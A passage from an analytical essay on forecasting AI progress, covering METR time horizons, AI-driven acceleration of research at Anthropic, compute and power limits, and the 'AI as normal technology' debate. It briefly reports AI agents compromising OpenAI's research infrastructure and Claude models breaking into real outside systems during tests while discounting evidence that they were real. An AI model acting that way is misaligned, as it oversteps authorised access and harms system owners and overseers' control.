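METR's formula can turn these success rates into time horizons. The middle of each group on a logarithmic scale is about 2.8 hours for the shorter tasks and 5.7 hours for the longer ones. A logistic curve through the two points gives these results:

| | 50 percent horizon | 80 percent horizon |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 51 minutes | 13 minutes |
| October 2026 | 2 hours 13 minutes | 16 minutes |
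| Implied doubling time | 5 months | 19 months |

In May, METR measured a 50 percent horizon of roughly 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview on its benchmark, about seven times the October figure for OpenAI's agents. The growth rates are much closer, with OpenAI's 50 percent horizon doubling in about five months and METR's trend for models since 2023 doubling every 4.3 months. On this evidence, the benchmark greatly overstates the length of real tasks that agents can do but gives roughly the right growth rate.

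The 80 percent column looks much worse for the benchmark, but it is much less certain, because 16 minutes is far shorter than the tasks used in the calculation. If agents had completed 32 percent of the longer tasks in October instead of 35 percent, the 80 percent horizon would have been 28 minutes, while the 50 percent horizon would have moved by only eight minutes.

### Naam's critique of the charts

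In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, the futurist Ramez Naam bases his case on the 80 percent horizon, which he puts at about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting for impossible requests and faulty tools, and about nine minutes at Google. He compares these figures with the horizons predicted from the models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Among models that METR has tested, a gain of about five points on the index has accompanied a doubling of the 80 percent horizon. By that rule, the horizon would be nearly nine hours at OpenAI, 33 times the actual figure, and just over six hours at Google, 41 times the actual figure. The original *AI 2027* forecast was too high by a factor of more than 100.

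Naam also argues that the gap is widening. This matters more than its size, because steady exponential growth would close even a hundredfold gap in seven doublings. OpenAI's internal version of the index has been rising by 16.4 points a year, according to the Russian summary. By Naam's rule, that should have lengthened the 80 percent horizon nearly fourfold between March and October, but in the table above it grew by less than a third. The 50 percent horizon grew 2.6-fold, so whether the gap is widening quickly depends on how reliable an agent has to be.

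The thirtyfold gap also comes from comparing real work with an extrapolation. The longest 80 percent horizon on the METR chart that Naam reproduces is Mythos Preview's four hours, 15 times OpenAI's 16 minutes.

Some of the remaining gap comes from whose working time is measured. METR timed skilled people who were new to each project, and Naam accepts that an expert in the field might be as much as ten times faster. A tenfold correction would cut METR's 16 hours to 1.6, below OpenAI's 2.2, and so eliminate the gap at 50 percent. At 80 percent, a roughly threefold gap would remain. But nobody timed people on OpenAI's tasks, so errors in the company's estimates could shift the comparison either way.

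METR's tasks are self-contained and known to be possible, whereas a real request may be ambiguous or depend on something the researcher forgot to mention. If a fifth of all requests were hopeless for such reasons, no agent could score above 80 percent even on the shortest tasks, and the 80 percent horizon would stay near zero however capable the agent became. Naam tries to adjust for this, and he says the remaining uncertainty does not change his conclusions much. OpenAI also found that researchers delegated longer and higher-level work as the year went on, which could have held success rates down, although grouping the tasks by length should remove part of the effect.

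The two measures also define success differently. A program scores METR's tasks, while the classifier labels whether an agent did what a researcher wanted. OpenAI's November figures cover only work that agents finished alone. In the September data, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one human intervention. An agent that needs one correction can save a researcher an afternoon, but the employer still needs the researcher to make that correction.

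These differences could account for most of the gap in level, and they weaken Naam's claim that the charts are simply wrong. They do less to explain why reliable performance improved so slowly. That part of his critique matters more for displacement, because an employer who wants to remove the supervisor needs an agent that rarely fails.

OpenAI's researchers still find the agents useful. In October, the median researcher's use would have cost $2,400 a day at list prices, or about $600,000 over 250 working days, although OpenAI does not pay list prices. In an internal poll, 27 of 28 researchers preferred the newest internal model to a mid-career engineer with a 2024 model, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026).

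Human researchers still supply most of the ideas. OpenAI's pretraining researchers credited people with every idea they considered central to GPT-6 Astra, released in September. Two months later, they said they had developed some of the ideas for GPT-6.2 Astra in conversation with Codex, the company's coding agent.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

An agent that needs supervision can still make its supervisor faster, so agents could speed up the trend long before they work reliably alone. The most detailed outside study of this is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Between 12 August and 29 October, METR's staff examined benchmark scores, data on training and computing power, and records that credited progress to particular employees. They also held about 15 interviews.

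Their main measure was Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, known as AECI. Since October 2025 it had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Mowshowitz explains in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that an earlier Anthropic estimate was about 1.7, and that it rose to 1.9 when Anthropic added newer internal models that nobody outside the company could use. METR would not be surprised if the true acceleration were as low as 1.3 or as high as 3.

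METR attributes about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI, with a lot of uncertainty, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Eighty percent of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, so AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast. AI Futures Project used the same figure in its November forecast.

Readers cannot check that share themselves. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defends the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He says the details are commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, but accepts that redacting them makes METR's work harder to check. METR also made public its finding that Anthropic's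 public risk report in August had understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

The study's most dramatic figure, which is also one of its least reliable, comes from informal polls on Slack, a workplace chat service. Employees who used the best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. This was double what staff had reported a few months earlier for Claude Mythos 5, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR considers the polls very weak evidence because people put little effort into their answers and because one person's output doesn't measure how fast the whole company is moving.

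METR (2026) found similar problems in a survey published in May. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. METR's own staff, who know how unreliable such answers can be, reported the smallest gains in value of any group.

Controlled trials have produced even lower figures. After finding that early-2025 tools slowed programmers by 19 percent, METR (2026) ran a second trial with later tools. With AI, returning developers took an estimated 18 percent less time on tasks and new recruits 4 percent less, but both confidence intervals included zero. METR suspects that the true gain is larger, because the developers and tasks most suited to AI were often missing from the experiment.

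Even if a twelvefold answer is accurate, the company could be moving less than twice as fast. Suppose AI speeds up 45 percent of the research process by a factor of 12 and leaves the rest, such as waiting for experiments to finish, unchanged. The whole process then takes 0.55 + 0.45/12, or 0.59, of its former time, so it is 1.7 times as fast.

The same caution applies to counts of code. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as from 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculates that each researcher's effective output has therefore at least doubled, if the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Some of his colleagues disagree.

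### Other explanations for the speed-up

METR acknowledges that the earlier period may have been unusually slow. Epoch AI found that progress had sped up since 2023 on three of four capability measures, apparently because of reasoning models, which improved two to three times as fast as other models. Naam adds that Anthropic's public record partly reflects the company catching up with its rivals. But reasoning models were already a year old in October 2025, so their arrival does not easily explain an acceleration that starts that month.

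Another possibility is that Anthropic spent more. Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, in which much of the speed-up seems to come from inputs, including money, that were themselves growing more quickly than before. The two economists do not settle what share of it was due to AI. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* describes similar doubts among researchers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. METR, however, is confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not cause the acceleration.

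Public figures allow a rough check. *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You) reports that Anthropic spent $433 million on computing and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Big Technology's *Anthropic’s IPO and Our Collective Leap Of Faith* (2026) puts its 2025 infrastructure spending at $7.3 billion. If these figures cover the same costs, spending grew by a factor of about 4.1 a year from 2023 to 2025 and about 4.5 a year after that.

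Steady growth in spending can explain a straight line on a capability index, but a steeper line would require spending to grow faster. If each doubling of spending added the same number of points, the change from 4.1 to 4.5 would have made the index rise less than a tenth faster, but it rose nearly twice as fast. So total spending on computing does not look like the main cause. Computing power could still have contributed if Anthropic moved some of it from serving customers to research, and these totals exclude Imas and Garicano's other inputs.

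The evidence from other companies suggests a smaller effect. OpenAI's models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025, only 17 percent faster than Epoch AI's estimate of 14 points a year for the frontier since late 2024, although the two figures cover different models and dates.

OpenAI has also published its models' log-perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of a text, so lower scores are better. Its *Perplexity and Intelligence* gives scores of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and below 0.8 for recent models. Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the score hardly changed in the nearly three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, then improved quickly in 2026. He adds that Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement.

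If it is real, capabilities kept growing for years mainly because of reasoning and other later stages of training, while pretraining (the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text) barely improved. One S-curve following another in this way can look like a single exponential. OpenAI attributes the steep gains of 2026 mainly to long-term investment in research and computing and only partly to automation, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*.

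Google DeepMind found no significant speed-up in October. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* reports that the company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, even though AI wrote most of its production code. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes. The company credited the above-trend score of its Gemini 4 Argon model to more computing power and organisational investment. But The News International reported that the company's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains in an interview published on 29 November.

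An interview remark is weaker evidence than a measured index, and the two statements may not conflict. Chipmakers needed ever more researchers to sustain Moore's law at a constant rate. If AI research is also getting harder, AI could be helping a lot without increasing the rate of progress.

### When a feedback loop sustains itself

AI can speed up AI research without setting off a runaway process. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Wu, 2026) shows that net acceleration depends on the product of the elasticities around each feedback loop. An elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity that results from a 1 percent change in another.

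Suppose, for illustration, that AI which is 1 percent better raises research output by 0.5 percent, and that 1 percent more research output makes AI 0.4 percent better. An initial gain of 1 percent then produces a further 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 percent, which in turn produces 0.04 percent, and so on. The total is

1 + 0.2 + 0.2² + 0.2³ + … = 1 / (1 − 0.2) = 1.25.

The loop adds a quarter to the original gain before fading out. If the product were 1, every round would add as much as the last, and the total would grow without limit. Wu estimates that the loops are not yet strong enough to sustain acceleration by themselves, though they seem to be getting stronger. In September, Naam estimated in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to do so, which corresponds to a current product of 0.1 to 0.2 in this example.

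METR's later finding makes a weak loop harder to believe, but it does not show that the threshold is near. Agents may have doubled Anthropic's pace by becoming good enough to use, and the pace may now stay at the new level. The next three years would then bring about six years of progress at the old rate. If the pace instead doubled again each year, they would bring 14 years of progress at the old rate (2 + 4 + 8).

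Cotra (2026) goes further in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculating that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the study. One year of faster growth is too short a record to tell these possibilities apart.

Wu also distinguishes narrow from broad capabilities, since AI could become much better at AI research benchmarks without becoming much better at other valuable work. METR's estimate covers well-specified tasks, and METR warns that an index of easily checked tasks may exaggerate the real improvement. AI could therefore rapidly speed up its own development inside an AI company while a law firm's work changes much more slowly.

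### Algorithms, computing power, money and electricity

Better algorithms let developers get more from the same chips. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, 2025) estimated that algorithmic efficiency was improving about sixfold a year. In December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithms had been the main source of recent growth in capabilities. This helps explain how progress could accelerate without faster growth in training compute. But Kaplan also thinks computing power may be the most important resource for AI research, because people and agents need it to test their ideas.

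Progress in algorithms may also depend on growth in computing power. Some improvements help large models much more than small ones, so they would contribute less if training runs stopped growing. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) accepts that this weakens the case for an intelligence explosion driven by software alone. But he guesses that AI companies measure algorithmic progress every few months, and training runs grow little in that time, so this growth would inflate their estimates only slightly.

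Anthropic's spending on computing cannot grow fourfold every year for long. It is now about $40 billion a year, and at that pace it would reach $160 billion in late 2027 and $640 billion in late 2028. Early in 2029 it would pass the roughly $920 billion a year that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle now invest together. Those five spent $230 billion in the third quarter of 2026, more than twice as much as a year earlier, according to Understanding AI's *19 charts that explain the state of AI* (2026). All but Microsoft now invest more than their operations bring in, so further growth depends increasingly on lenders and investors.

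Anthropic expects to spend $518 billion on infrastructure over the next decade, an average of about $52 billion a year, and it cannot cancel about 80 percent of the total. Its present contracts commit it to far less than a fourfold increase every year, though it can sign more if its revenue keeps growing.

AI needs about $3 trillion in revenue by 2030 for the data centres already planned across the industry to earn a normal return, The Economist estimates in Infobae's *¿Podrá el auge de la IA generar suficientes ingresos para ser sostenible?* (2026). That is nearly a tenth of what all workers in the mostly rich countries of the OECD now earn. A capability trend that depends on this much investment also depends on customers adopting AI quickly. If firms take decades to adopt it, as proponents of the "normal technology" argument expect, there may not be enough money for the next doublings.

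Electricity supply grows far more slowly than AI budgets. The International Energy Agency projected in November 2026 that data centres would use 1,000 terawatt-hours a year by 2030, Asianet Newsable reported. That implies growth of about 16 percent a year from 2025, when they used about 485 terawatt-hours, according to Enlit World. The agency also expects delays in grid connections and shortages of memory, chip packaging and power equipment. Computing power can grow faster than electricity use because each generation of chips does more with the same energy, but multiplying computing power several times over each year would require much more than these efficiency gains.

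None of these limits will necessarily stop the trend in 2027. METR saw no sign of a bottleneck in algorithms, data or computing power that would prevent further progress over the following 12 months. It is not confident of this, because its view changed several times as it received more information, and Anthropic redacted the analysis. The limits on money and power matter much more for forecasts that reach into the 2030s.

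### Pauses and delays

The companies can also choose to go slower. In July 2026, after AI agents compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. In August it put further security restrictions on Astra, and the following week the computing power allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59 percent in the workloads OpenAI analysed. Increased allocation to other models offset about 85 percent of that fall.

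On 30 November Dario Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the decision. As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research.

The delay is evidence against the claim that competition leaves a leading company no choice, but its effect may be very small. Forecasters at AI Futures Project estimated in December that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, and Anthropic is continuing smaller-scale research in the meantime.

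A slowdown across the industry would be harder to offset. Fortune (2026) reported in September that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had called for companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules. He has since proposed that developers agree not to exceed certain limits, based partly on log-perplexity, until they can monitor their models better. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceX's AI division supported a similar call from Amodei in September, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump opposed it.

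## The "AI as normal technology" thesis

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor base their view of AI as a normal technology on the gap between advances in AI research and their use in practice. Even if Anthropic has nearly doubled the pace of its research, a hospital or a law firm still has to decide what to do with the results. Narayanan and Kapoor set out this view in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay of about 15,000 words that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025, two weeks after *AI 2027* came out.

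Narayanan and Kapoor make three claims in calling AI "normal". They describe present-day AI as a tool that people can control. They predict that its effects on the economy will take decades, with people still in charge. They consider this the median outcome and attach no probabilities to it. They also recommend treating AI like other powerful technologies and making institutions resilient, without drastic measures against superintelligence.

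A technology can be normal in their sense and still have large effects. Their examples are electricity and the internet, and in AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), the text of a conference keynote, Narayanan puts AI on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. They also don't predict that AI will stop improving. Many readers warmed to the thesis after GPT-5 disappointed them in August 2025, but *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) says these readers may have misunderstood it, because the thesis is that effects will be slow even if capabilities advance rapidly. Someone who holds the thesis can therefore accept that the trend continues and still dispute the later steps in the displacement argument.

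### Four stages from a model to the economy

The framework adapts an older theory of how innovations spread. Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, and the products then diffuse through the economy. Narayanan and Kapoor split diffusion into early adoption, when people start using the products, and adaptation, when organisations and laws change to suit them. In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan gives each stage an example, a way to measure it and some causes of delay:

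| Stage | Example from software | Measure | Causes of delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Large language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowd around popular ideas |
| Innovation | A code editor with AI | Studies of how much the product helps its users | Unreliable models, the last steps to a finished product |
| Early adoption | Individuals building simple apps | Surveys | Learning curves, safety |
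| Adaptation | Software tailored to each person or team | Economic indicators | Changes to organisations, laws and norms |

METR's time horizons and Epoch AI's capability index belong in the first row, and employment in the last. Narayanan thinks adaptation takes decades. In July 2026 he said it had not really started even in software engineering, where people have taken up AI unusually quickly.

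The stages also depend on one another, because a product often has to be in use before its makers can improve it. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, learned in a few hours to play chess better than any person by playing against itself. Developers of self-driving cars used a similar loop, in which better software allowed more driving, which produced better data. This took them over two decades because letting cars learn by crashing would have been too dangerous. Most jobs are less dangerous than driving, but a travel agent's mistakes still cost money, and much of what an organisation's employees know has never been written down.

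### Safety and regulation

Narayanan and Kapoor find that where mistakes can hurt people, practice lags decades behind research. They had earlier listed about 50 uses of software to make decisions about individuals by predicting their behaviour, such as whether a defendant will reoffend. Most still relied on simple, decades-old statistical formulas, and none used the type of neural network behind modern chatbots.

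One reason is that nobody can foresee every way a complicated model might fail. Epic, a maker of hospital software, sold a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and swamped doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, and that input could not help a doctor who had not yet spotted the disease.

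Regulation makes this caution compulsory. The US Food and Drug Administration supervises medical devices, and the European Union's AI Act sets strict requirements for high-risk uses. Narayanan and Kapoor expect governments to add rules where new dangers appear, as they did after the "flash crash" of 2010. Automated trading probably contributed to that sudden fall in share prices, and regulators responded by introducing automatic halts.

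This is good evidence about courts and hospitals, but most office work is neither regulated nor dangerous. For the rest of the economy, the thesis depends more on AI products being unreliable and organisations being slow to reorganise.

### What benchmark scores leave out

GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10 percent on the US bar exam, but Narayanan and Kapoor think the score reveals very little about how well AI could practise law. The exam rewards recall, which language models are best at. Sorting legal requests by topic is easy to score because each request has a right answer. Automating the preparation of filings would change the profession far more, but filings are hard to score because competent lawyers would disagree about strategy. Narayanan and Kapoor think that in other fields, too, the easier a task is to score, the less it resembles professional work.

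Forecasts have the same problem. When "AI as Normal Technology" was written, forecasters on the website Metaculus gave a 95 percent chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" by 2040, but the question defined parity by exams in mathematics, physics and computer science.

Later evidence supports the "AI as normal technology" thesis on reliability. In his keynote, Narayanan reports his team's study of models released over about two years. Accuracy rose dramatically, but reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. The team counted an agent as reliable if it gave consistent results, coped with small changes in its surroundings, knew when it had failed and failed in ways people could repair. In OpenAI's own data, the 50 percent horizon grew much faster than the 80 percent horizon, which also suggests that reliability is lagging.

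A single accuracy figure can hide whether an AI agent's failures are predictable. An agent that scores 70 percent may succeed every time at seven out of ten kinds of task, so an employer can give it only those seven. Or it may fail unpredictably three times in ten at every kind of task, so somebody has to check all its work. None of the benchmarks Narayanan's team examined could distinguish these two agents.

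### From doing the work to directing it

In their April 2025 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor predict that more and more human work will consist of telling AI what to do and controlling it. They compare this to the Industrial Revolution. Most jobs before it were manual, whereas factory workers now spend much of their time monitoring machines and dealing with breakdowns. To control AI, they favour audits, monitoring, limited access to sensitive systems and automatic shut-offs, which allow a few people to supervise a lot of automated work. They oppose having a person approve every decision an AI makes, because that would lose most of the benefit and the person would end up approving decisions without checking them.

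In *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) test the idea on programmers. They divide the work into deciding what to build, writing it, and delivering something the team can take responsibility for. They cite a study of 100,000 developers in which AI agents increased the amount of code eightfold but the number of software releases by only 30 percent.

Simple arithmetic gives a similar result. Narayanan estimates that writing code is perhaps a third of the job. If AI makes that third eight times as fast and leaves the rest alone, the job takes 2/3 + 1/24, or about 0.71, of its former time, and output can rise by about 41 percent. If writing code took no time at all, output could rise by at most 50 percent.

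The limit holds only if people do all the deciding and delivering. If AI also halved the time those take, output could rise to 2.7 times its former level. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that better models alone will not shorten these stages, because a company needs somebody who understands the product and is accountable for it. This argument is convincing for accountability, which is legal and social, but less so for checking, which depends partly on skill. In the keynote, Narayanan says that evaluating AI systems is very resistant to automation. But four months later, METR found that AI models had improved at designing such evaluations.

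The "and won't" in the title is also stronger than the data support. The same article cites Federal Reserve economists who found that US employment of software engineers is still growing, but about 3 percentage points a year more slowly than it would have without AI. If that continued for ten years, there would be about a quarter fewer of these jobs than without AI. Narayanan and Kapoor think the true effect is smaller, because the study could not count people who left to work for themselves.

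### Gebru and Bender on "AI hype"

A much stronger dismissal appeared in MIT Technology Review on 22 September 2026. In *Don't be fooled by this summer of AI hype*, Gebru and Bender (2026) argue that AI companies spent the summer exaggerating what their products can do. Timnit Gebru founded the Distributed AI Research Institute, and Emily Bender is the linguist who co-wrote *The AI Con*.

Gebru and Bender complain that companies announce a feat, the press repeats it breathlessly, and experts later find it less impressive. OpenAI said that Astra, its newest model, had solved mathematical problems that had been open for at least ten years. According to Gebru and Bender, mathematicians were stunned at first, then found the results less new than they had seemed, and some accused the company of plagiarism. When AI models broke into other companies' systems, security experts blamed OpenAI's failure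 to take basic precautions. Gebru and Bender object to the phrase "rogue models" because it makes the product sound superhuman and lets its maker avoid responsibility.

Their point about responsibility stands up well. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic describes four tests in which Claude models broke into real outside systems. The company had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a human configuration error had connected them to the internet. However, Anthropic found that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. Whoever was to blame, the software did get into the systems, which is hard to reconcile with the view that its abilities are mostly marketing.

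Results in mathematics also count against them. OpenAI's results on the local smoothing and Poincaré conjectures came out within eleven weeks of the essay, and a computer has checked the main theorems, so their correctness doesn't have to be taken on trust from a press release. The check doesn't settle who deserves credit for the ideas, and the complaints about plagiarism may still have merit.

Gebru and Bender make a better argument that the companies chose mathematics and programming because a program can check the answers in both, which saves developers from paying people to judge each one. This is a good reason not to infer from AI's proof of a theorem that it can run a marketing department. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, goes further and denies that the term refers to a coherent set of technologies. If so, it would be a mistake to generalise from one success to another,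 but her claim fits 2016, when separate programs played Go and read X-rays, better than it fits a single model that writes code and solves mathematical problems.

New results like these do little damage to Narayanan and Kapoor, because their argument starts after the capability exists.

### Electricity in factories

Narayanan and Kapoor base their claim that reorganisation takes decades mainly on the economic historian Paul David's account of how American factories adopted electricity. A steam-powered factory had one large engine, which drove every machine through shafts and belts. Most owners who first tried electricity replaced the engine with an electric motor but kept the shafts, and they gained little. The large gains came when owners gave machines their own motors, which let them arrange the machines in the order of the work. They then had to change how they hired, trained and supervised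 people. The gains did not show up in productivity statistics until nearly 40 years after Edison's first power station opened in 1882.

Only part of that delay has a counterpart in AI. In 1899 electric motors still supplied less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in American factories, and it took about two more decades for them to reach half. Utilities had to build power stations and string wires. Factory owners also had steam plants that still worked, and it made no sense to scrap a sound building for a better layout. People can use AI over existing networks on computers they already own, so an accountant can try it without new equipment or a new office.

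The slow discovery of how to organise the work remains, along with retraining and changes in the law. Software firms went through plenty of this with earlier technologies, so it doesn't depend on buildings and wiring. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that air traffic control, which is almost entirely information work, still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, although the disadvantages of not modernising it are plain. Old record systems and scattered data may slow the adoption of AI, as steam engines in good condition once slowed the switch to electric power.

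The analogy therefore supports a delay but gives no reason to expect the same 40 years. Narayanan's recent estimate for reorganising work is shorter, at "a couple of decades". That would be about right if wiring and old buildings caused half of the original delay, but nobody has measured how much of it they caused.

Narayanan and Kapoor have also changed their minds about why AI seems to spread so fast. They first attributed this impression to a cognitive bias, but they now think it has a real cause, which is that new features reach everyone at once. In the 1990s a family might wait years for computer prices to fall and meanwhile learn to use the internet at work. Today people have to decide whether to use each new AI feature the day they hear of it, even if they usually decide not to.

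### Counting adoption

Estimates of adoption vary enormously because they count different things:

| What the survey counts | Share |
|---|---|
| US adults who used generative AI, August 2024 | 40% |
| US working hours in which people used it, August 2024 | 0.5 to 3.5% |
| US employees who use AI at work at least a few times a year, third quarter of 2026 | 53% |
| US employees who use it at work daily, third quarter of 2026 | 16% |
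| US businesses that use AI, late 2026 | about 25% |
| Companies reporting any effect on operating profit, 2026 | 37% |

The 2024 figures come from a study that Narayanan and Kapoor cite. It estimated that generative AI had raised labour productivity by 0.125 to 0.875 percent. At both ends of the range, the study assumed that people got 25 percent more done while using AI, so the total is small because they used it for few hours.

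The employee figures come from Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (November 2026). Fewer than a third of employees who use AI at work use it every day, and one short question a day counts as daily use. The share of businesses using AI comes from Census Bureau survey data, which Fortune reported in December. Among computing and publishing firms, that share is above 60 percent.

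The last figure is from McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026). The share of companies reporting an effect on profit is higher than the share the Census Bureau finds using AI at all, which is possible only because the two surveys cover different groups of companies. McKinsey's result is more informative as a trend, because the share had not risen since the previous survey and "any effect" can be very small.

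The surveys seem to show the third stage of the framework, in which many people have started to use AI but few organisations have adapted to it. They fit the thesis but cannot prove it, because the early part of a rapid change would look the same. For example, a technology used by 25 percent of firms would reach all of them after two more doublings.

Narayanan and Kapoor have good reason to object to the popular chart showing that ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months. They say early growth comes from curious people with time to spare, and about a year later the figure had only doubled. They also thought it significant that, almost a year after ChatGPT gained "thinking" models, fewer than 1 percent of its users chose one on any given day. But the slowdown did not last. More than a billion people now use AI, and the leading companies' revenue has been growing faster than the number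 of users, which suggests that some customers are using AI very heavily.

### Objections to slow diffusion

The main reply came from the other side of the *AI 2027* debate, in AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. Scott Alexander and his colleagues dispute six claims, including that advanced AI will be slow to diffuse, that progress has strict speed limits, that superintelligence is close to meaningless, and that people can keep AI under control without first giving it the right goals.

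Critics of the claim that AI will spread slowly have argued that it may remove barriers to its own adoption. People had to redesign factories around the dynamo, but an AI agent can itself write the code that connects it to old software and train the staff. Suppose a hospital would need ten years to reorganise around AI: one to choose a system, three to connect it, two to retrain people and four to get new rules approved. If AI does the connecting and retraining ten times as fast, those five years become six months and the total falls to five and a half years, four of which are spent getting the rules approved.

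Narayanan and Kapoor argue that many limits on AI lie outside the system, so AI cannot overcome them by improving its own design. Narayanan's favourite example is clinical trials, which often take 10 to 15 years and require thousands of patients. The argument is persuasive for medicine but less so for advertising, because an agency can adopt AI without a trial or a regulator's permission.

"AI as Normal Technology" also says that AI, like the electric motor, will disappoint as a drop-in replacement. The analogy is weakest here. A company can take on a new employee without redesigning itself, because the employee learns how things work there. Present models don't learn this way, but one that did would be much more like a new employee than a new motor.

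Another objection is that average adoption may not matter much if a few firms move fast. Suppose a firm with 5 percent of a market rebuilds itself around AI and can charge half as much as its rivals. If its share doubles every year, it will have 80 percent of the market after four years, even though most of its competitors never adapted. Surveys would show slow adoption for most of that time.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect safety to restrain such firms. Among self-driving companies, Waymo had a reputation for caution and became the leader. Cruise was more aggressive, lost its licence and was due to close in 2025. Uber had a notoriously lax safety culture and had to sell its self-driving unit. These cases are some evidence that careless firms lose. But Waymo is also a newcomer that built its business around the machine, and it took customers from existing taxi firms without those firms having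 to adapt. Waymo took a very long time to reach that point, which is consistent with both sides' views.

A third objection is that effects can begin inside the AI companies. Slow adoption by law firms does not hold back AI-assisted research at Anthropic. Narayanan replies that nothing a company achieves in its laboratory will suddenly put everyone out of work. This is a strong answer about employment, because other employers still have to act, but a weaker one about safety. He and Kapoor hold that AI's risks arise when people deploy it, not while companies develop it, yet Claude broke into outside systems during tests. If a test with an internet connection counts as deployment, then some deployment takes place before any customer or regulator has had a say.

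### What the authors have revised

In September 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor thought that AI developers were nowhere close to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better successors. They said little about it because they did not expect it to lead to superintelligence, but they admitted in a footnote that their whole thesis was more likely to be wrong if someone achieved it. By July 2026 Narayanan was telling AI researchers that recursive self-improvement was achievable in the lab and that his framework was correct "unless and until" there was a discontinuity of this kind.

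He now distinguishes between self-improvement, humanlike AI, AI that transforms the economy, and superintelligence, which people often conflate, and he argues that none of them implies the others. For example, an AI might improve its successor's speed, which a program can measure, but not its creativity, which nobody knows how to measure. He agrees with people who say that AGI is already here, if they mean that present models could transform the economy once organisations had adapted. On that view, a pause in AI research would not stop the transformation.

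His team has begun to test agents on open-ended research. It gives them a few thousand dollars and a problem that human researchers have solved, but whose solution is not yet published, and those researchers judge the results. Narayanan and Kapoor's *At a glance* lists an August 2026 article on the first two case studies, titled "AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research". Two cases are few, but the result agrees with what OpenAI's researchers said about who supplied the ideas for GPT-6 Astra.

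In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor named translators among the few occupations with substantial job losses from AI. In 2026 Narayanan cited translation as a striking case of employment that had stayed more or less stable, a shift that has drawn little notice. Both statements could be true if they describe different countries, or if one describes freelancers and the other staff, but they suggest opposite conclusions about AI's effect on translators' jobs.

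The name has also drawn objections. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer?*, reads an interview with Narayanan as describing a future in which chief executives leave most big decisions to AI, and asks how that can be called "normal". *AI is Not Normal Technology* suggests that Narayanan and Kapoor's essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that "AI as Technology" would have been a better title in an ideal world. They also call their core claim almost tautological, since it amounts to saying that there are many steps between a capability and its effect on society. Few people would deny that, but their prediction that the steps will take decades is worth arguing about.

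### Common ground with the authors of *AI 2027*

The two camps have agreed on one way in which that prediction could fail. On 12 November 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor published a joint statement in Asterisk with Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen, three of the people behind *AI 2027*. The statement, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, contains eleven points of agreement. Nicholas Carlini, an AI researcher, brought the two groups together and wrote the first draft.

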